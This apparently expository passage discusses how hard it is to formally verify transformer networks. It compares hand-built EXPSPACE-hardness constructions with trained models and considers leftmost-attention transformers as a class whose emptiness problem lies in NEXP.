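The networks in the EXPSPACE proof are hand-built. Trained ones may be much easier to verify, just as solvers have handled some large trained ReLU networks even though the general problem is NP-complete. Training also seems unlikely to produce long counters by accident, since Transformer Programs struggled to learn two-digit addition, which requires the same kind of carrying as incrementing a binary number. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact solutions.

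But a trained model can be hard to verify even if it doesn't contain a huge counter. Z3 failed to finish on the double-histogram program at a length short enough to check by enumeration. Some trainable architectures also include the operation that the hardness proof depends on. Brösamle's exact-match heads, for example, select the latest matching key, which is how the tiling network finds the same column in the previous row. Nobody has shown that training produces long counters this way, but the architecture does not prevent it.

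Bergsträßer and colleagues propose looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters. This would give a guarantee for every model in the class, whichever one training produces. They identify one candidate, the transformers in which every head attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties to the left. For these, the LTL formula needs only the operator $P$ (right-hand column of the earlier table), and emptiness is in NEXP, the class of problems whose positive answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time. This upper bound is better than EXPSPACE but still exponential.

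The restriction also removes useful abilities. Without position encodings, leftmost heads cannot read the previous token or find the most recent write. Both Transformer Programs and Brösamle's models select the closest or latest match when there are several. Neither Bergsträßer and colleagues nor Jerad and colleagues trained models with this restriction, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.
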